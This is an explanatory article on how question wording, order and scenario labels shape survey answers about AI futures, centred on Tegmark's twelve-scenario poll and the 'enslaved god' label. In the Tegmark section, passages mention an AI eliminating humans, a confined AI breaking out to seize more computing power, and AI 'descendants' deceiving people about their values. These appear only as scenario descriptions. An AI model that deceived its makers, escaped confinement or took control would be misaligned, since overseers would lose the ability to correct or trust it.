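# How question wording, framing and scenario labels shape stated preferences about AI futures

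## How survey answers are formed and what can shift them

Pollsters ask people which future with artificial intelligence (AI) they want, how fast it should come and what risks they see in it. The answers are stated preferences, meaning what people say they want when asked, as opposed to what their choices show. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) documents that governments cite such surveys in policy documents and that AI companies use them in planning. Yet in polls by the Pew Research Center and Ipsos, two large polling organisations, the same public appears about evenly split over AI or heavily worried about it, depending on the question. Knowing how people form their answers helps explain this difference.

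### From question to answer

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, described answering a survey question as a four-step process, whereas opinion researchers had long assumed that respondents already hold an opinion and merely report it. *The psychology of survey response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) later presented the theory at book length.

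Suppose an interviewer asks whether companies should be free to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance in almost all intellectual tasks. The respondent first has to interpret the question, including what such a thing would be and who would control it. They then search their memory for beliefs, feelings and images that seem relevant. This search is never complete, and Tourangeau and Rasinski liken it to drawing a sample that over-represents whatever comes to mind most easily. The respondent then weighs what they have recalled and combines it into a judgement. Finally, they have to fit the judgement to one of the answers offered, and may edit it to avoid contradicting an earlier answer or making a bad impression.

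Earlier questions can interfere at any of these steps. Tourangeau and Rasinski ran an experiment on the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure then before the US Congress. One group answered a block of questions about inflation directly before the question on the bill. A second group answered the same inflation questions scattered through the questionnaire, and a third answered only unrelated ones. Support for the bill was 27.5% after the block, 8.8% with the questions scattered and 12.5% with the unrelated questions. More than half of each group said they didn't know. Some respondents had evidently taken the bill for an anti-inflation measure because they had just answered questions about inflation. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with another unfamiliar issue and a self-explanatory question.

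Earlier questions can change people's answers to later ones, even on familiar issues such as abortion. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed this "order effect" by asking whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Fewer respondents said yes if they had first been asked about a case where the baby is likely to have a serious defect. One plausible explanation is that respondents compare the two cases and find the woman's reason less serious.

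Many respondents are less diligent than the four steps suggest. In a later review, *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged that the model is still productive but needs two additions. One is satisficing, or doing just enough work to produce an acceptable answer. The other treats the interview as a conversation, in which people read meaning into the way a question is put. Both bring in motives and social pressures that a purely cognitive account leaves out.

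### Answers as samples of considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, built a more ambitious theory on the idea of sampling from memory. They started with a 1980 survey in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions twice, six months apart, about relations with Russia and the level of government services. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. The political scientist Philip Converse had argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion and choose almost at random to oblige the interviewer. His critics replied that people do have stable attitudes, but vague questions measure them badly.

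Zaller and Feldman accepted neither account. Most people, they argued, have too many opinions on an issue, and the opinions conflict. Their unit is the consideration, which they define as a reason for favouring one side of an issue over the other. Three axioms do the rest:

1. Most people possess opposing considerations on most issues.
2. People answer by averaging across the considerations that are salient at that moment.
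3. Chance partly decides which considerations come to mind, and those a person has thought about recently have an advantage.

Suppose a person holds six considerations about AI, four against it and two in favour, and answers according to whichever one comes to mind. If all six are equally likely to come to mind, the person will oppose AI in two interviews out of three on average. The chance of giving the same answer in two successive interviews is (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 56%, even though the person has not changed their mind. If an earlier question about medicine makes each favourable consideration twice as likely to come to mind as each unfavourable one, the chance of a favourable answer rises from one in three to one in two. Random variation between interviews and systematic order effects therefore both arise from which consideration comes to mind.

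Zaller and Feldman drew on a study in which interviewers questioned 457 people in May 1987 and 360 in June about job guarantees, aid to black Americans and government services. The interviewers also recorded what came to mind. Among respondents who had to stop and think aloud before answering, roughly three quarters showed some conflict on each issue. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more public spending, saying the schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts, saying government had grown too big, and did not mention schools.

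People's remarks also correlated with their answers, though Zaller and Feldman concede that this cannot prove that the thoughts produced the answers. Some people surely recall an opinion they formed long ago. Zaller has since acknowledged that the model overlooks attitudes that are harder to shape, such as those of voters who judge by their group's interests. So the model fits best when people are torn or have thought little about the issue.

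### Worlds nobody has lived in

Most questions about AI futures ask about situations nobody has experienced, such as life alongside superintelligence. People answering a question about the local hospital can draw on their own visits and their neighbours' complaints, but more of an answer about AI futures has to be a constructed preference, one that people form while answering, from whatever comes to mind. Tourangeau and Rasinski note that people who know and care little about an issue may build an attitude from superficial cues in the situation. They cite decision research by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, which similarly found that people without well-formed opinions can express different preferences after subtle changes in how a problem is posed.

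When a survey asks about a future nobody has seen, respondents may rely mainly on the scenario's name to work out what it means. They also draw on what they remember from films, headlines and the pollster's own description. They may favour the present merely because it is the present (status quo bias), and their judgement depends partly on predicting how they would feel in an unfamiliar life (affective forecasting).

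Someone who has never heard the word superintelligence may still have firm views about freedom, work or God, and can draw on them to answer a question about it. Wording probably matters less where a question touches such commitments, and less again as an issue becomes familiar. *Forbid Or Allow?*, by Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News, describes a suggestive case. CBS News and the New York Times asked Americans whether the Iraq war had been worth its costs. The question described the outcome as "the result of the war" for a random half of respondents and as "removing Saddam Hussein from power" for the other half. Early in the war, mentioning Saddam raised the share who thought the war worth it. In later polls the difference was small or absent. Opinions may have hardened as the war went on, although a single series of polls cannot rule out other explanations.

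### What a change of words can do

Researchers use the term "wording effect" for any difference in answers caused by a question's wording. The term covers three things that call for different reactions.

Changing the wording of a question may also change what it asks. In a poll of 1,035 American adults, Morris (2026), in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, found 45% in favour of an "amnesty program" giving legal status to people who had entered the country illegally, and 47% against. For a "path to citizenship", the figures were 76% and 18%. The path to citizenship was open only to immigrants who had lived in the country for at least ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check, while the amnesty question contained no such conditions. A person could therefore consistently reject one and support the other. Morris attributes the whole gap to wording, but it is impossible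 to tell from this poll how much comes from the word "amnesty" and how much from the conditions, since both changed together.

Wording can also bring different considerations to mind without changing the proposal. Researchers call it a framing effect when two descriptions of the same facts produce different answers. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether someone who opposed all churches and religion should be "allowed to speak" in their town or, in the other version, "allowed the freedom to speak". Approval was 65.8% without the word "freedom" and 71.7% with it. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries. The effect appeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but in none of the other six. Silber and colleagues conclude that it arises only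 where freedom is an especially prominent value. On this account, the word worked by reminding people of something they already cared about.

Finally, the wording may change only how an opinion is recorded. Two people with the same lukewarm view can be counted in different categories if they are given different answer options.

Changing which considerations people think of, or how their answers are recorded, distorts the measurement of an opinion, whereas changing the question yields an accurate answer to a different question. But "distorts" can be too strong a word. Tourangeau and Rasinski point out that context sometimes leads people to apply a norm whose relevance they had not noticed, and that the change of mind can last. In a well-known Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73% of those first asked about American reporters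 in Russia. The earlier question presumably reminded people of fair play. It is hard to say which percentage is the public's real view, so a pollster who reports only one leaves out relevant information.

### Forbid and allow

Donald Rugg published the most thoroughly studied wording effect in 1941. He asked half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Not allowing speeches and forbidding them are the same in practice, so the two halves should have agreed. Frankovic reports that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) gives the figures as 62% and 46%. The two pairs are compatible if the lower figures include people with no opinion in the total and the higher ones leave them out, which would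 mean that about one respondent in six had no opinion.

Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s, and other researchers did so in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Klein and colleagues ran it with 6,292 participants in 36 samples, 25 of them American. The difference was statistically significant and in the same direction as Rugg's in 97% of the samples. Few findings about survey wording have a better record, but the effect does not appear on every question. In the 1989 US General Social Survey, 19% would forbid marriages between black and white people and 32% would not allow them, a gap of 13 points. In the same survey, the gap was one point for a speech by an admitted communist, which 34% would forbid and 35% would not allow.

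Rugg explained the gap by saying that the word "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties "more apparent" (quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*). If so, the wording changes which considerations people weigh. Hippler and Schwarz, in *Not forbidding isn’t allowing* (1986), attributed the gap to indifferent people, who endorse neither a ban nor a permission and so say no to both questions. They supported this with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. In Rugg's higher pair of figures, 46% would not forbid the speeches but only 25% would allow them, so their account implies that about a fifth of those with an answer would have said no to either question.

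Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, considered two explanations for why "forbid" and "allow" questions get different answers. Either the two verbs lead people to different attitudes, or people find the same attitude and match it differently to the answer options. In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), she favoured the second explanation, concluding that respondents hold similar attitudes under both wordings but translate them differently into yes and no, so neither question is more valid. Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, analysed both replies and response times. Their results suggest that the threshold for answering yes is higher for "forbid", so that someone mildly opposed to the speeches would decline to allow them but would not support a ban.

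On present evidence, the choice between "forbid" and "allow" mostly affects how an opinion is recorded, unless people also read arguments. In the three experiments of *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, a total of 655 participants read points for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Those considering whether to forbid the thing moved further from their initial attitudes than those considering whether to allow it. If a pollster presents the case for and against a ban on some form of AI before asking about it, framing the question as a ban may therefore affect people's opinions as well as how they are recorded.

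### Split ballots and the play of chance

Rugg's design is a split-ballot experiment, in which the researcher randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question and compares the answers. The researcher can assign versions by flipping a coin, as Frankovic notes, or by using the last digit of a telephone number. Two separate polls usually differ in date, sample and surrounding questions as well as in wording, and any of these could explain a gap between their results. Random halves of one sample receive different versions of the question but otherwise differ only by chance. This is true even in an opt-in sample, which is made up of volunteers, although the effect may be larger or smaller among volunteers than in the whole population.

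Luck can still produce a gap, and the standard error of the difference measures how large a gap to expect from it. If a share p1 of the n1 people in one half give a certain answer, and a share p2 of the n2 people in the other half, the standard error is

sqrt( p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2 )

The standard error is how far the observed gap would typically be from the true one if the pollster repeated the experiment many times with new respondents. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of more than about two standard errors. The formula assumes simple random sampling, and weighting usually makes the true uncertainty larger.

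The 44 papers on public attitudes to AI that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed had a median sample of 607. Splitting a sample of that size between two question wordings leaves about 303 people per version. With shares of 62% and 46%, the lower pair of figures from Rugg, the standard error of the difference would be 4 percentage points. The 16-point gap is four times as large, too large to put down to chance. With the 65.8% and 71.7% from Schuman and Presser's "freedom" experiment, the standard error would be about 3.8 points and the gap only 5.9, so a survey of the median size could easily miss a real effect that small. A researcher would need about 960 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

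A small sample can be mistaken for a failed replication. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment about foreign reporters, replacing the communist countries with North Korea or another suitable country, the order effect was significant in only 36% of their samples. Many of those samples had around 100 people, giving a standard error of up to 10 points. When the samples were combined, the effect was clear, and the results varied from place to place no more than expected by chance.

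Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, observe that a factual question has a true answer against which researchers can, at least in principle, check the replies, but an opinion question does not. A split ballot can therefore test whether two wordings produce different answers, but it usually cannot show which wording is better, however large the sample.

### When a result counts as robust

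Readers can judge a finding by whether it keeps the same direction when the measurement changes. Four such changes matter most for polls about AI.

- **Wording.** Other words for the same proposal should leave the same side ahead. Rugg's finding passes in one respect: under both verbs, more people would restrict the speeches than would permit them. The claim that three quarters would do so fails.
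- **Order.** The result should survive different preceding questions and a different sequence of answer options.
- **Response format.** It should hold whether people agree or disagree with a statement, choose from a list or give a percentage. Agree/disagree items are a known weak point because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. YouGov, a polling company, ran experiments of its own after disputes among pollsters over such scales and over one-sided wording.
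- **Pollster.** Another organisation, with its own respondents and habits of question-writing, should find the same thing.

A result that has met only one or two of these tests may still be true, but its exact percentage deserves little trust.

Passing all four shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is informed. If people share a misunderstanding, their answers can stay the same under every change of wording that doesn't correct it. If every pollster had asked about the Monetary Control Bill right after questions on inflation, they might all have found the same support for a measure that respondents had misidentified. Researchers can guard against this by finding out what people take the question to mean before the survey begins. Of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues examined, 38 had no participant feedback at the design stage.

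## Tegmark's poll on twelve futures and the label "enslaved god"

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), by the MIT physicist and Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark, describes twelve possible futures with AI over the next 10,000 years. One question in an online survey released with the book in August 2017 asked people which of the twelve they preferred. In one of them, the "enslaved god", humans confine a superintelligence and put it to work. People who reject this future may be objecting to the arrangement or only to its name.

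### The respondents and the questions

Anyone with internet access could take part, so the respondents were an opt-in sample. In *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*, which also featured podcasts and videos about the book, Kumar (2017) invited the institute's subscribers to answer. In the book, Tegmark sent readers to a companion website and advised them to note their preferences before reading about the scenarios, then check afterwards whether they had changed their minds. Some respondents had probably read a whole chapter about the twelve futures, while others may have seen only a short summary of each.

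*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 respondents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018), the survey drew over 50,000 people in 2017, though this figure may include visitors who never answered. A share of 50% would have a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points in a random sample of 14,866, but a large sample does not correct for bias if the institute's followers think differently from everyone else. Tegmark also displayed the running results on the same page as the survey invitation, so later respondents could see how earlier ones had answered.

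Tegmark also asked whether people wanted superintelligence, who should control it, what a future civilisation should strive for and whether life should spread into the cosmos. He also asked whether an AI helper should be conscious or "like a zombie", able at best to pretend to be conscious. On the results page, this last question comes before the twelve futures. If respondents saw the questions in that order, some had just been thinking about whether machines can feel, which could have made them more likely to object to enslaving one.

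The results page shows the shares only as charts. Tegmark described some findings in an April 2018 TED talk, which is transcribed on the subtitling site Amara. He did not name the survey and mentioned only a recent opinion poll, but the topics match. He said that most people wanted superintelligence and that they agreed most widely that life should spread into the cosmos. They agreed much less about who should be in charge, and there was "total disagreement" about the role of humans. He gave no percentages and did not say how the twelve futures ranked. No published text appears to give the share that chose the "enslaved god", so the main thing left to examine is the wording of the questionnaire.

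### What the names add

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) lists the twelve names with the short descriptions from the book, and Tegmark linked to this list from the results page. The table separates what happens in each future from words that judge it or describe how people feel about it. Cyborgs are people with machine parts, and uploads are human minds that have moved into computers.

| Name | What happens | Judgements and feelings in the description |
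|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live together under property rights | They coexist "peacefully" |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society and enforces strict rules | Most people "view this as a good thing" |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live together without property, on a guaranteed income | They coexist "peacefully" |
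| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence prevents anyone from creating another and otherwise interferes little | Progress is "forever stymied" |
| Protector god | An almost all-powerful AI secretly promotes human happiness | Humans keep a "feeling of control" |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth | The results can be "good or bad" |
| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humans | The AI sees humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste |
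| Descendants | AIs replace humans | Humans get a "graceful exit" and feel like proud parents |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans | They feel like zoo animals and "lament their fate" |
| 1984 | A human-led surveillance state bans certain AI research for good | The state is "Orwellian" |
| Reversion | Humanity returns to a society without modern technology | None, beyond a comparison with the Amish |
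| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out by other means before creating superintelligence | The cause is "mayhem" |

"Reversion" is close to a plain name, whereas "utopia" means an ideal society. In the book, Tegmark points out serious drawbacks of the libertarian version. Because it protects only property rights, some people could live in squalor or indentured servitude, and a vindictive person could legally torture an uploaded copy of an enemy. Someone who saw only the name and the short description would not learn about these drawbacks.

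Two of the scenario names contain the word "god". The "protector god" is described as "essentially omniscient and omnipotent", so the word roughly summarises the description. The description of the "enslaved god" mentions superintelligence but no such unlimited powers, so "god" adds something that the description lacks. Joined to "enslaved", it may sound blasphemous to a religious person, and others may find the phrase arrogant or merely strange. How often people react in these ways is unknown.

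Both the "benevolent dictator" and "1984" scenarios involve mass surveillance. In the book, everyone living under the benevolent dictator has a bracelet or implant that lets the AI watch, punish, sedate or execute them, but the short description mentions only "strict rules". "1984" is named after George Orwell's novel about a totalitarian regime. Respondents can therefore tell from the names alone which government is supposed to be kind, though they could also prefer the dictatorship because its AI ends poverty and disease and lets people choose among very different ways of life.

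The "zookeeper" is also closer to the benevolent dictator than its name suggests. Tegmark calls the dictator's Earth "a highly enriched zoo environment", and in one version of the zookeeper future the AI keeps people healthy and entertained with virtual reality and drugs. The main difference is how much the AI cares about human lives. The dictator aims to give people education and fun, while the zookeeper meets their physical needs, keeps them safe and gives them just enough variety to be interesting to watch.

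Neutral versions of three options might read as follows.

| Original name | Neutral name | Neutral description | What the rewrite removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved god | Contained superintelligence | Humans confine a superintelligent AI and decide how to use it. It produces vast wealth and new technology, which they can use well or badly. | The ideas of slavery and divinity |
| Zookeeper | AI rule over a small human population | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive and controls the conditions they live in. | The comparison with zoo animals and the unhappiness |
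| 1984 | Enforced ban on superintelligence | A human government monitors the population and permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. | The comparison with Orwell's regime |

The first rewrite changes almost nothing except the name, because the original description was already fairly neutral. The other two also remove judgements from the descriptions. None of the new names is perfectly neutral ("contained", for instance, may suggest that the AI is dangerous), but someone could choose any of the three without appearing to endorse slavery, captivity or tyranny.

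### Verdicts inside the descriptions

Renaming the options would not be enough to make them comparable, because several descriptions include how the inhabitants feel. A respondent may believe that constant policing by an AI would make people miserable, but the description of the benevolent dictator states that most people approve. The respondent can accept that premise, which leaves little to object to on the inhabitants' behalf, or ignore it and judge a different future from the one in the question. The zookeeper description instead gives respondents a reason to reject that future, because the people living in it "lament" their lives.

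Telling respondents how a scenario's inhabitants feel has some merit. How people feel is surely part of what makes a future good or bad, and people often mispredict their own feelings, so a stated feeling spares them a guess. A philosopher might use the benevolent dictator this way, to ask whether contentment without freedom is enough. But a poll that includes the inhabitants' feelings cannot show whether the public expects to like being ruled by an AI. The survey also treated its options unequally, because the description of the benevolent dictator includes the inhabitants' approval, while the description of the enslaved god leaves out how either the humans or the AI would feel.

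The feelings that the scenarios attribute to people matter most in the choice between "conquerors" and "descendants", because humans die out in both. Tegmark finds the two futures "remarkably similar" in the long run, differing only in how the last generations fare and what they believe will happen after them. He adds that the supposed descendants might be deceiving people about their values. A large gap in support between these options would therefore mostly reflect the last humans' comfort, which may rest on a false belief.

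Other researchers have also included value judgments in their scenarios, sometimes for good reason. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes a survey item headed "Dystopia", which asks how likely it is that AI will overtake governments and impose a regime unacceptable to most of humanity. In a question about likelihood, the judgment helps define the event. If people were asked whether they wanted such a regime, the same wording would nearly determine their answer. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) sketches societies with names such as "AIs as equals" and "AI as farmed animals". These names help readers picture how people might treat machines they believe to be conscious, but as answer options they would raise the same problem as "zookeeper".

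### The case for "enslaved"

Tegmark had purposes other than measuring preferences. In a 2017 radio interview, Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?*, he said he wanted to get people thinking about the future, not to tell them which one to have. He writes in the book that he chose the twelve scenarios to span the range of possibilities, without claiming the list was complete. Striking names suit this kind of discussion because people can remember them and argue about them.

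Tegmark also has a moral reason for using the word "enslaved". In the book, he asks whether a confined superintelligence, if conscious, would be condemned to obey the whims of inferior minds for ever. AI researchers call such confinement "boxing", and he remarks that one could equally call it "imprisonment in solitary confinement". He then recalls that slave owners defended slavery by claiming that slaves were inferior or better off enslaved, and he sees similar arguments in how people talk about animals and machines. In the TED talk, he again referred to moral qualms about "enslaving superior minds".

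On this view, the supposedly neutral name "contained superintelligence" is the misleading one, because it describes the arrangement from the keepers' side and leaves out the harm it may do to the being they keep. Avoiding the word "slavery" would not have made a nineteenth-century questionnaire about "plantation labour" fairer. Philosophers are not the only people with this concern. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), based on a repeated survey of US adults, found high moral concern for AI, which grew between 2021 and 2023.

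The same survey found a strong and growing sense of threat from AI. One person can hold both of these views, which are opposing considerations in Zaller and Feldman's sense. "Enslaved" draws attention to how humans might treat the machine, while "contained" draws attention to the danger it might pose to them. A poll that uses only one of these words is likely to pick up more of the concern that word raises.

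The comparison with slavery also assumes that the arrangement has a victim, which Tegmark leaves open. He suggests that designers might create a superintelligence that enjoys serving people or has no emotions, in which case its position could be morally better than that of a human or animal slave. They might also build one with no consciousness, though he considers this a risky gamble because if such an AI escaped and wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to experience anything. Another option is to let the AI enjoy its own virtual world in return for some work, but it would then have a motive to break out and seize more computing power. Depending on the kind of AI, "enslaved" could therefore be an accurate description or only a metaphor.

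A better questionnaire would state the possible harm to the AI in the description. One randomly assigned group could read that the AI suffers and wants to be free, another that it feels nothing, and a third that nobody knows. The differences between the groups would show how much the AI's experience matters to people. Using both "enslaved" and "contained" as labels within each group would show how much the label changes the answers.

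Descriptions can change opinions on such matters. In an experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public, in groups of about 250, imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. They then answered on a five-point scale from opposition to support, scored here from −2 to 2. The average was 0.25 when the description included safeguards, 0.04 in the control group and −0.70 when safeguards were absent. In the version without safeguards, 60% were opposed, compared with 34% in the control group.

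### How similar futures split the vote

The choice of options can distort a result even if every name and description is fair. In its summary of Tegmark's chapter, the website Innovation Vista sorts the twelve futures into five in which humans and superintelligence coexist, four in which something prevents superintelligence, and three in which humanity dies out. Of the five coexistence futures, only the enslaved god leaves humans in charge of the superintelligence. People who would accept a free superintelligence therefore have several options, compared with one for people who want humans in charge of it.

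Suppose that 100 people consider four of the coexistence futures and rank them as in this table. All the numbers are invented.

| People (invented) | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Enslaved god | Protector god | Libertarian utopia | Benevolent dictator |
| 24 | Libertarian utopia | Protector god | Benevolent dictator | Enslaved god |
| 23 | Protector god | Libertarian utopia | Benevolent dictator | Enslaved god |
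| 18 | Benevolent dictator | Protector god | Libertarian utopia | Enslaved god |

If the poll records only first choices, the enslaved god wins with 35 votes, although 65 of the 100 people like it least, because they split their votes among the other three futures. Leaving out the benevolent dictator would change the winner without anyone changing their mind. Its 18 supporters would move to the protector god, which would win with 41 votes to 35 for the enslaved god and 24 for the libertarian utopia.

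Pairwise choice, in which people compare two futures at a time, avoids this problem. In the example, the protector god beats the enslaved god by 65 to 35, the libertarian utopia by 76 to 24 and the benevolent dictator by 82 to 18. With full rankings, the pollster can make the same comparisons and also run elimination rounds, each time dropping the future with the fewest votes and passing those votes to each voter's next choice. The benevolent dictator would be eliminated first and the libertarian utopia second, and the protector god would then beat the enslaved god by 65 to 35.

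These methods can give different results. Pairwise majorities can even form a cycle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The methods still show when a future that comes first is also the one most people want least.

Tegmark writes in *Life 3.0* that he is curious how readers would rank the twelve futures from best to worst. Ranking them all would be hard work, and comparing every pair would take 66 questions. A survey could instead give each respondent a few pairs chosen at random. With five pairs each, the 14,866 respondents would have judged every pair about 1,100 times.

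The names would still affect a ranking, since someone put off by "enslaved god" could rank it lower in every comparison. In a poll of first choices, the name might lose the option votes while divided opposition helped it. Even if Tegmark had published the option's percentage, readers could not tell from that alone how much the name mattered.

### The AP-NORC question on human control

A poll in October 2026 worded a similar idea far more attractively. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked US adults how important various government aims for AI were. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said this about protecting workers, roughly half about promoting innovation, and slightly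 fewer about competing with China.

An "enslaved god" is also an AI under human control. If people endorse human control in one poll but reject the enslaved god in another, the name is an obvious possible explanation, but comparing the polls cannot prove that it has an effect. No share was published for the enslaved god, so the size of the gap is unknown. The polls were also taken nine years apart, and one surveyed US adults in general while the other relied on volunteers from an institute's audience.

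The questions also differ. AP-NORC asked about AI in general, and "human control" could mean an off switch or a set of laws, which is much less restrictive than confining a superintelligence forever. AP-NORC's respondents could also rate every aim as very important, whereas Tegmark's poll asked people to choose one of twelve futures.

The phrase "human control" is itself appealing, and answers about it vary with the question. When voters in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* were asked to choose the bigger worry, more picked AI disrupting the economy than AI falling out of human control. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that between 45% and 54% wanted AI not to be used at all for certain decisions. A total ban goes further than human control, so these lower figures are compatible with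 the AP-NORC result. But they suggest that "8 in 10" measures agreement with a broad aim more than support for any particular arrangement.

Tegmark's own survey allows a closer comparison because it included a separate question about who should be in control if superintelligence arrives. The same people answered that question and chose among the twelve futures, so differences in date and sample would not affect the comparison. If many who wanted humans in control avoided the "enslaved god" future, it would be more likely that the name put them off. Even then, some of them might have preferred a future in which humans stay in charge because nobody builds a superintelligence.

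Only random assignment could show whether Tegmark's labels affected the answers, and there appears to be no published randomised test of them. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, found no significant difference in 2018 between questions about "AI", "robots" or both, but those terms do not imply a judgement of a whole society. A test of the twelve futures would need to vary names and descriptions separately, or its results would be as hard to interpret as those of the "amnesty" poll.

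Tegmark had more than enough respondents to test the label's effect. If half of the 14,866 had seen "enslaved god" and the other half "contained superintelligence", with the same description, each group would have had about 7,400 people. If about one in ten chose the option, the survey would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 1.4 percentage points.

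## Experiments on what AI is called

Unlike Tegmark, other researchers have randomly assigned names to test whether the name alone changes answers. Several of these experiments are about AI, but the standard example of a large effect comes from American survey questions about poverty.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems. In 1984 its researchers began giving random groups of respondents different names for the same items. *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith, 1987) reports that in 1984, 25% of those asked about "welfare" said the country spent too little on it, compared with 64% for "assistance to the poor" and 69% for "caring for the poor". The gap between "welfare" and "assistance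 to the poor" is about 13 times its standard error.

The gap also lasted. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) covers 15 surveys and about 29,300 people, and the gap averaged 43.7 points and never fell below 38. Polls by several other organisations, some from as early as 1968, show gaps of a similar size.

The researchers also renamed ten other items, but most of those answers changed much less than the answers about "welfare" did. The table lists the five largest gaps.

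| Wording with more support | Wording with less support | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance to the poor | Welfare | 43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | 26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | 10.2 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | 7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | 6.4 |

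The gap was 4 points for education and at most 1.3 for the other five items. Even "foreign aid" and "assistance to other countries" drew nearly the same answers. Some of the larger gaps also involve more than a change of name, since "solving" and "halting" imply success and "rising" implies that crime is going up.

A common explanation for why "welfare" gets less support than "assistance to the poor" is that white Americans associate "welfare" with black recipients. Smith tested this with 20 questions about race. Racial attitudes predicted support for welfare spending and for assistance to the poor equally well, so they cannot explain the difference. Smith's preferred explanation is that "welfare" also makes people think of waste and bureaucracy. In 1984, opponents of welfare spending were more likely than its supporters to call their taxes too high, while opponents of assistance to the poor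 were less likely than its supporters to do so. The link between opposing welfare and calling taxes too high did not appear in 1985, although it appeared in four of six surveys overall. The survey had no direct question about government waste, so Smith's explanation is plausible but unproven.

In *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (1989), Rasinski found that wording changed answers about aid to big cities in 1984 more among people with more education. Among people with some college education, 18% wanted more "assistance to big cities" and 51% wanted more spending on "solving the problems of big cities". Among those who had not finished high school, the shares were 30% and 49%. If wording worked by swaying people with weak opinions, it should have mainly affected the less educated. Rasinski concludes that even small changes of wording alter what people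 take a question to be about, but concedes that the evidence for this is indirect.

Di Carlo, in *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?*, holds that the two phrases refer to the same thing. Most of the money in the main American welfare programme went on benefits other than cash, such as child care and job training, and Di Carlo suggests that people who knew this might accept that the phrases are equivalent. Other researchers treat the equivalence as an assumption that needs testing, as the title *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption In Question Wording Experiments* indicates. "Assistance to the poor" could also cover free clinics, school meals or homeless shelters, and someone might, without contradiction, want more of these and less of a particular cash benefit.

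One of Smith's comparisons supports the doubters. Food stamps are a form of assistance to the poor, yet they were at least as unpopular as welfare. People may like the aim of helping the poor more than any actual programme, although Smith suspects that food stamps share welfare's reputation for waste. Either way, the 44-point gap probably reflects both a reaction to the word "welfare" and a difference in what people think the two terms cover.

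### "Algorithm", "robot" and "artificial intelligence"

The term used for AI also affects how people judge it. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 397 people, most of them British, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", with no further description, and rated the thing it referred to. The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed and 36% of the variation in how tangible it seemed. It accounted for less of the variation in competence (18%), controllability (14%), human-likeness (14%) and complexity (11%). Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms, and as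 less controllable than a computer, a computer program or a robot.

Some of this is to be expected, because a computer is easier to picture than an algorithm. Ratings of what the system can do are a better test of the name's effect. The same participants compared the system with a human at thirteen tasks, and no term differed significantly from "artificial intelligence". The largest estimated difference was 0.14 on a five-point scale. Ratings varied far more by task, and were 1.73 points lower for diagnosing mental illness than for identifying faces. With only about 40 people per term, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a quarter of a point. Langer and colleagues also suspect that the comparison with humans led people to treat all ten terms as meaning "not a human".

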